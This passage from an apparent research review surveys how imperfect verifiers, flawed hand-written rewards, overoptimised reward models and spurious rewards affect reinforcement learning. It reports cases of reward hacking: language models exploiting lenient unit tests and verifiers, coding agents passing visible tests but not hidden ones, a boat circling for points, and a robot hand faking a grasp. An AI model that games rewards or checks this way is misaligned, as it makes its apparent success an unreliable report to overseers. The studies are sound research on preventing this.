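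They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a digit-replacement task in which the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits, and the model had already learned to copy it in some of its responses. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of test responses that the verifier accepted to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the responses were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task makes errors unusually easy to find, and the theory's guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces.

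### Errors tied to particular questions

Unlike a rewarded keyword, which works on every question, a gap in one problem's unit tests helps only with that problem, so learning to exploit it may bring little reward elsewhere. In July 2026, Zhang tested the effect of such gaps in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses and thresholds. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 Python problems for 400 steps in two groups of runs, with five random seeds per group. One group used the short original test suites, and the other used the much larger set of extra tests.

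The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger set. On 292 held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the larger set were only 0.20 points better. The upper 95% confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. However, training improved scores by about two points in total, so a loss of 0.75 would still be a substantial part of the gain.

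About 15% of the programs that earned a reward by passing the original tests failed the extra tests. Zhang's audit found that only 47.6% of these failing programs were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. The share of rewards that went to bad code was therefore closer to 7%.

That share didn't grow during training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and GRPO rewards a wrong program that passes the tests as much as a correct one, so training didn't directly favour wrong programs over correct ones. Zhang also predicted where the errors would occur by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measuring how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training.

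Two other models of similar size showed the same link between the check and later errors. Training them for 800 steps, with three seeds each, also produced no growth, although a four-point rise would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. These results cover only short problems and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't rule out exploitation by a more capable model or in longer tasks.

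A wrong answer key is also tied to a particular question, but it rejects the right answer as well as accepting a wrong one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang re-examined a data set from earlier work whose keys were intended to be wrong and came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked incorrect. Eight of the 20 keys they sampled were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used language models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

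After training on these problems, the same model was less accurate than after clean training, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another maths competition. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for the answer's format. With several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

The source of the wrong answers matters because the model was already likely to repeat them. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the key contains that wrong answer, the model is rewarded 30% of the time, always for the wrong answer, and training makes the existing mistake more common. Average reward was 149% higher with these keys than with correct ones, and the model's responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias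 loop.

The average drop in score across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. With half the keys wrong, five alternatives to standard GRPO, including methods for limiting updates and correcting for noise, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

Human mistakes had a similar effect in a task where models turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals. Correcting the examples also raised the number of usable ones from 228 to 600, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing harmful rewards and how much from having more good data.

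### Generous verifiers and misranked responses

Most of these studies check only the final answer or the behaviour of a program. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which an automatic checker can also check the model's reasons exactly. The model explains why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so the checker can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision.

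The true reward is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), apart from small penalties. Precision P is the share of cited features that matter, and recall R is the share of a minimal set of features that the explanation cites. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three plus five others, P is 0.375, R is 1 and the reward is 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives this explanation the full score.

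Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact verifier and with seven kinds of degraded verifier. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier during training | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
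| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only recall | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |

When verifiers ignored irrelevant features, the model padded its explanations with them. A verifier that checked only the decision gave every response in a group the same reward on 137 of 150 steps, so the model learned almost nothing. Random misreading by the verifier weakened the reward signal. The verifiers with a missing rule or merged features, and the judge, did little harm because they still ranked explanations in roughly the right order.

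A test before training helped predict which outcome would occur. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations and measured its selection error, the chance that it scored the worse one higher, counting a tie as half an error. The selection error was 50.4% for the decision-only verifier and 20.8% for the one that checked sufficiency. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, and used a short pilot run to find how often it gave equal rewards.

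When the same amount of misranking reached the updates, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A repeat with different software and models gave a ratio of 3.2, but the 95% interval was 1.0 to 10.5. Both ratios are per unit of misranking. In the main experiment, misreading 15% of features did about as much harm as ignoring padding.

The test did not predict the size of the damage. Training on the sufficiency check reduced performance by about 0.22 in the original experiment but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the ten repeat runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. A second set of tasks, based on real policies, was too easy to show measurable damage.

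Plesner and colleagues saw a similar danger when they replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's validation reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it trained with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct code, but a larger share of the code the smaller judge accepted was wrong. They did only one training run with each judge.

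### Reconciling "good enough" with "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive", but the two teams' main experiments used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a question came up, and they state that these don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang gave each affected question the same wrong answer every time, one the model already tended to produce.

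A given percentage also means different things for random flips and wrong answer keys. Flipping rewards 50% of the time gives right and wrong answers the same average reward on every question, and Qwen3 8B did much worse with these flips than with clean rewards. Wrong keys for 50% of questions leave the verifier accurate on the other half, and the models in that experiment lost only 3 to 7 points. At 10%, models lost 0.6 points with random flips and 1.5 with wrong keys. The tasks differed and the confidence interval for random flips was wide, so these numbers do not conflict.

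In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of a reward error determines what kind of effect it has on learning, and its rate determines how large that effect is. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

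Wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes fit this scheme poorly. Gupta and Joshi class them as errors a policy can't exploit, but the model in Zhu and Kang's experiment collected far more reward from them than from correct keys. It repeated old mistakes on particular questions instead of learning one trick that works on all of them, which may be why accuracy fell gradually rather than collapsing.

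The evidence behind the survey's conclusion is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Gupta and Joshi list four disagreements that remain open:

- Researchers disagree about why random rewards sometimes improve Qwen models' maths scores.
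- Rewards based on a model's own confidence were stable in short runs but led to collapse in longer ones.
- Combining judges in a way that allows for their shared mistakes helped in one study and did little in another, and neither study tested it in reinforcement learning.
- Some researchers advise designers to prioritise precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, while others recommend maximising Youden's index.

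The evidence on precision differs between random and systematic errors. With random errors, *Rate or Fate?* found false positives more harmful at the same value of the index, but OLMo did worse with false negatives in the arithmetic experiment. With systematic errors, the arithmetic results favour a strict verifier, since the models could usually work around its rejections. A verifier with low precision can still be useful, however. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier with a precision of 25% to 39% improved training when researchers used it to weight votes between answers, but made training worse when they used it to filter answers out.

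## Experiments that optimise a proxy reward harder and harder

The experiments on verifier errors mostly varied the reward. Other researchers keep one flawed reward and vary how hard the agent optimises it, by training for longer, using a larger network or choosing from more samples. In the railway example, true reward rose under light optimisation, then collapsed as optimisation became heavier. Trained agents often, but not always, show the same rise and fall.

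### Hand-written rewards and more capable agents

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress. Circling took some skill, because the agent had to time its loop to hit the targets as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

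In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents are more prone to such failures. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes everything the designer cares about but in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological error uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures too small an area. The main experiments varied the size of the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

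| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed, not short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | – |
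| COVID-19 policy | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk, not cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The sudden drops came with a change in behaviour. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose ten highway cars travel at 30 metres per second if no car merges, and all eleven travel at 25 if one does. Stopping that car on the ramp raises the average speed of the eleven from 25 to 27.3, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

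Other measures of capability gave similar results. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infections, which gave the COVID-19 agent better information, lowered its true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although using a larger network did not lower it.

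Some of these failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger insulin models reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a loss because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might disagree. The larger COVID-19 models kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because restrictions without visible infections might cause unrest.

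Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where the true reward fell. A designer who sees the two rise together early in training therefore can't rule out a later drop in true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one of the five tasks.

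More capable agents can also do better at the real task. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the true score.

Recent results with language models differ on whether more capable models exploit proxy rewards more. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, models from three families hacked the reward 45% to 50% of the time. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests, and found smaller gaps for stronger models. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, so the difference came from their scores on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had some gap. Greater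 capability can thus help a model find an exploit, but it can also help the model do the task without one.

### How often experts write flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues deliberately put faults in their rewards, while Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for faults in rewards that other researchers had published. Of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. They studied eight of these 13 in detail, and none of the eight papers discussed whether rewarding such habits could change which policy was best.

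A simple check on a reward function for driving is to compare the return for a car that crashes halfway through its trip with the return for one that stays parked. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash loses 20. Crashing halfway returns 50 − 20 = 30, while staying parked returns 0. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return.

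Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash under each reward function before driving earned less than staying parked. In the example, raising the crash penalty to 150 makes a crash return −100, so one successful trip makes up for one crash. Driving then earns more than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 15 kilometres per crash. Raising that threshold to 100,000 kilometres would take a penalty of 1,000,000. By this measure, even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

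Small penalties are useful because a large one can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. They saw no blatant loopholes in the published driving policies, perhaps because designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error.

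Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience write a reward function for a small grid world. The agent's task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose one reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

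In 53% of cases, the submitted reward favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers rank the states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. Drinking is a means to eating, but the agent receives 0.3 at every step when it is hungry and not thirsty, even if it never eats. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The faults were also easy to miss, since 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners.

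People who design a reward by trial and error can also fit it to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true performance. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

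The study used one simple task in one-hour sessions, and some participants were undergraduates, so its percentages may not hold for professional teams with more time. But the task was also easier than most real ones. Nearly all participants added rewards for progress, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

### Overoptimising a learned reward model

When a reward model is fitted to human preferences, measuring the true reward throughout training would take many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one in each of 100,000 pairs, then used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally,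 they optimised a language model's responses for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which moves the policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

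best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each curve. (This β is not the weight of a KL penalty.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends down.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

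If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4), with a gain of 0.8. This is equivalent to choosing the best of about 147 responses. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises the divergence to 10 and lowers the gain to 0.53, and at a divergence of 16 the gain is zero. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of 20.

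Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the curve correctly up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods.

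Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak gain from 1.79 to 2.24 and moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to one of 41. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

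A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it did not exploit the proxy more. The gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly equal. This contrasts with the results of Pan and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and both policies were already fluent before training.

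Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because both limited how far the policy moved. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the falling curves, because with such errors the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to a shift towards responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should reduce this problem. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, dividing a run into k rounds adds βd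 log k to the gain, but Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. If π is the best policy under a KL penalty, the reward equals the penalty weight times log(π/π₀), up to a constant. DPO treats this scaled log-ratio as the policy's implicit reward and trains the policy so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

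Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven weights on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the data.

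The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust. The policy also serves as the reward model here, so this fits the finding that larger reward models help. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence for a hump-shaped curve than for either formula.

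Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to gaps in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is equally low whether each has a probability of 50% or nearly all the probability goes to C, which nobody has judged, and A and B split the rest equally. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

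### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

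σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives the two limits separately. A policy that ignores rewards gains nothing on average. A policy whose divergence from that one is at most K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is average. The expected maximum of N normally distributed values is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, which gives the term with M. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the combined limit. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives the full ranking, and then picks the best relevant one.

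Suppose σ is 1, p is 1% and M is 100,000. The data limit the gain to 3.90, and ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only to 4.45. If K is 4, the gain can't exceed 2.83 with either amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the peak gold score followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while the square root of M (0.803) and M itself (0.571) fitted much worse. With larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M. It also fitted well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference.

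They advise setting the divergence budget K near log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. In the example, log(1,000) is 6.9, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 2,700 responses. Doubling the number of comparisons would justify choosing from roughly twice as many responses.

Because engineers don't know p, this rule is more useful for adjusting the budget than for choosing it. The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls. Its ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so optimising beyond the limit neither raises nor lowers true reward. Real proxies can fall short of this ideal, and checking quality independently is still the most direct way to find the peak. The experiments mainly tested the effect of M, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of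 training a policy.

### What a gold model can show about human judgement

A gold model lets researchers measure overoptimisation cheaply and without inconsistent labels. In the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's labels were always consistent, yet the gold score still fell. A limited proxy and a shift in the responses are therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, even without human inconsistency.

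The gold score also comes from a model, so it can be wrong. One of the prompts used by Gao and colleagues was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The usual answer, a sponge, had a gold score of 0.48. A strange answer about potholes, which the proxy ranked highest among 30,000 responses, had a gold score of 0.55. Individual scores are noisy, and the curves average over many prompts, which reduces the noise but does not remove any consistent bias in the gold model.

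Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, especially when they have similar architectures and training data. An experiment can't detect an exploit that works on both. A gold model that agrees well with people on ordinary text may still be unreliable on heavily optimised text, which is where the curves turn down.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) illustrates these difficulties with story writing. Its gold model has 32 billion parameters and agreed with the ranking implied by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Votes measure quality only indirectly, and it is unknown how often the model agrees with people about stories written by the trained policies.

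They used the gold model to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before choosing between two stories and some of which answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories. But when the judges supplied preferences for training a policy, those that answered at once produced better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating (based on head-to-head comparisons) of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other policy peaked at 961. As in the experiments on reward variance, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how useful it was for training a policy.

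The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful. The gold model answers immediately and was trained with the same method as the judges that did better, so it may share some of their preferences. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different model as the final judge, but the results were inconclusive.

Even a gold model that matched human labels perfectly would not fully capture what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human judges approved, so a gold model that matched their labels would have scored the trick as a success.

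## Capability gained from wrong, random or missing rewards

In some experiments, the agent's performance improves even though the reward is useless or misleading from the first step. This differs from overoptimisation, where the reward is useful at first and becomes misleading later. Whether the agent has become more capable in general depends on the kind of improvement.

A gain in general capability should show up on unseen tasks, ideally ones published after the model's training data ended. It should also show up in several model families, since a quirk of one family's earlier training can look like an effect of the reward. Finally, it should raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to 60%, it has mainly made an existing ability more reliable, because the model's pass@16 was already 97%.

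### Large gains from useless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They changed only the rule for awarding a reward of 1. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows its gain after 300 steps.

| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
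| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is the hardest to explain because these rewards contain no information. The model gained 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 0.1%, 30% or 70%, though the chance affected how fast it learned.

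The wrong labels are a less extreme test. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, and that the model still had to produce a readable answer to earn a reward. When Zhu and Kang removed supposedly wrong labels that were right, training on the remaining labels did no better than rewarding format.

These gains mostly did not extend to other model families or to newer questions. Spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. The AIME 2025 questions postdate the training data of every model in the study. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

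### A useful habit

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

Shao and colleagues tested whether using Python itself improves accuracy. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4%, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for the word "python" also improved its maths. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted any response containing that word ruined Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy. The effect of rewarding a habit depends on how well the model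 performs when using it.

Code accounts for only part of the improvement. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 95% would have added about 10 points. Shao and colleagues also withheld rewards from answers that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping, but wrong labels still raised the MATH-500 score by as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also encouraged other useful behaviors, such as repeating text less.

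### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

Random rewards give every response an expected advantage of zero, so their effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that ratio clipping prevents this. In their experiments, clipping limited changes in the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) to 20%.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.02. If this rises above 0.024, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but allows those that would lower it, so the average update lowers it. Below 0.016, the average update raises it. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes its probability down. Clipping therefore favours tokens that are already likely, which reinforces the model's existing behaviour.

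With clipping, random rewards made the model write code more often and raised accuracy by about 21 points. Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. Two of these left clipping in the program but made only one update per batch, so it never took effect. None of the three gave a reliable gain, but results without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved considerably.

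Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, which is nearly the opposite result. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

This calculation is less conclusive than it seems because it compares typical sizes. The ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, so a much smaller but consistent bias could still add up over many updates. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation.

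### Stronger models and random rewards

Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on how often the model is already right. In a group of 16 responses of which n are right, correct rewards for the right responses exceed the group mean by a total of n(16 − n)/16. By their calculation, random rewards reduce this total by an average of 4 when half the responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The variance of this reduction also falls, from 1 to 0.44.

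They infer that stronger models are more likely to improve. But the average loss equals the original total for every n, so random rewards don't, on average, push a model towards correct responses, however strong it is. The calculation helps to explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why those scores rise.

Random rewards also improved a model outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply after training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

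Chen and colleagues conclude that memorised test questions can't explain the effect. The Qwen result suggests that memorisation doesn't guarantee a gain. The Llama result is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, both its base model and its teacher model show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

### Memorised questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 benchmark by showing it only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

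Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so that the model could not have memorised them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step calculations. The answers often had many decimal places, so the correct reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the model's answer was to the right one.

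With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outscored the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly destroyed performance.

This result is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains on MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, a long calculation may give a model less opportunity to use a helpful habit such as restating a word problem as code.

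Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing it with a version trained on spurious rewards. MATH-500 answers were more predictable to the trained version, but the full text of questions and answers was less predictable. For Llama, both were less predictable after such training.

Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. They then built a detector that weakens 50 units in layer 19 when a question looks memorised. They tested it on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The detector flagged 79 of them, and weakening the units made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. It flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. On one other recent benchmark, it flagged 3 of 100 questions, and accuracy fell by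 one point.

The intervention shows that some of the gains depend on these units, but 109 of the 128 gains remained after it. The remaining gains may depend on memories stored elsewhere or on something other than memory. Yan and colleagues also set the detector's threshold so that it would rarely respond to questions from a comparison set, which partly explains the lack of effect on new benchmarks.

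### A low starting score

Part of the gain may be an artefact of how researchers tested the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained model than official or standardised tests had. Some trained models scored worse than the untrained model did when it was tested properly.

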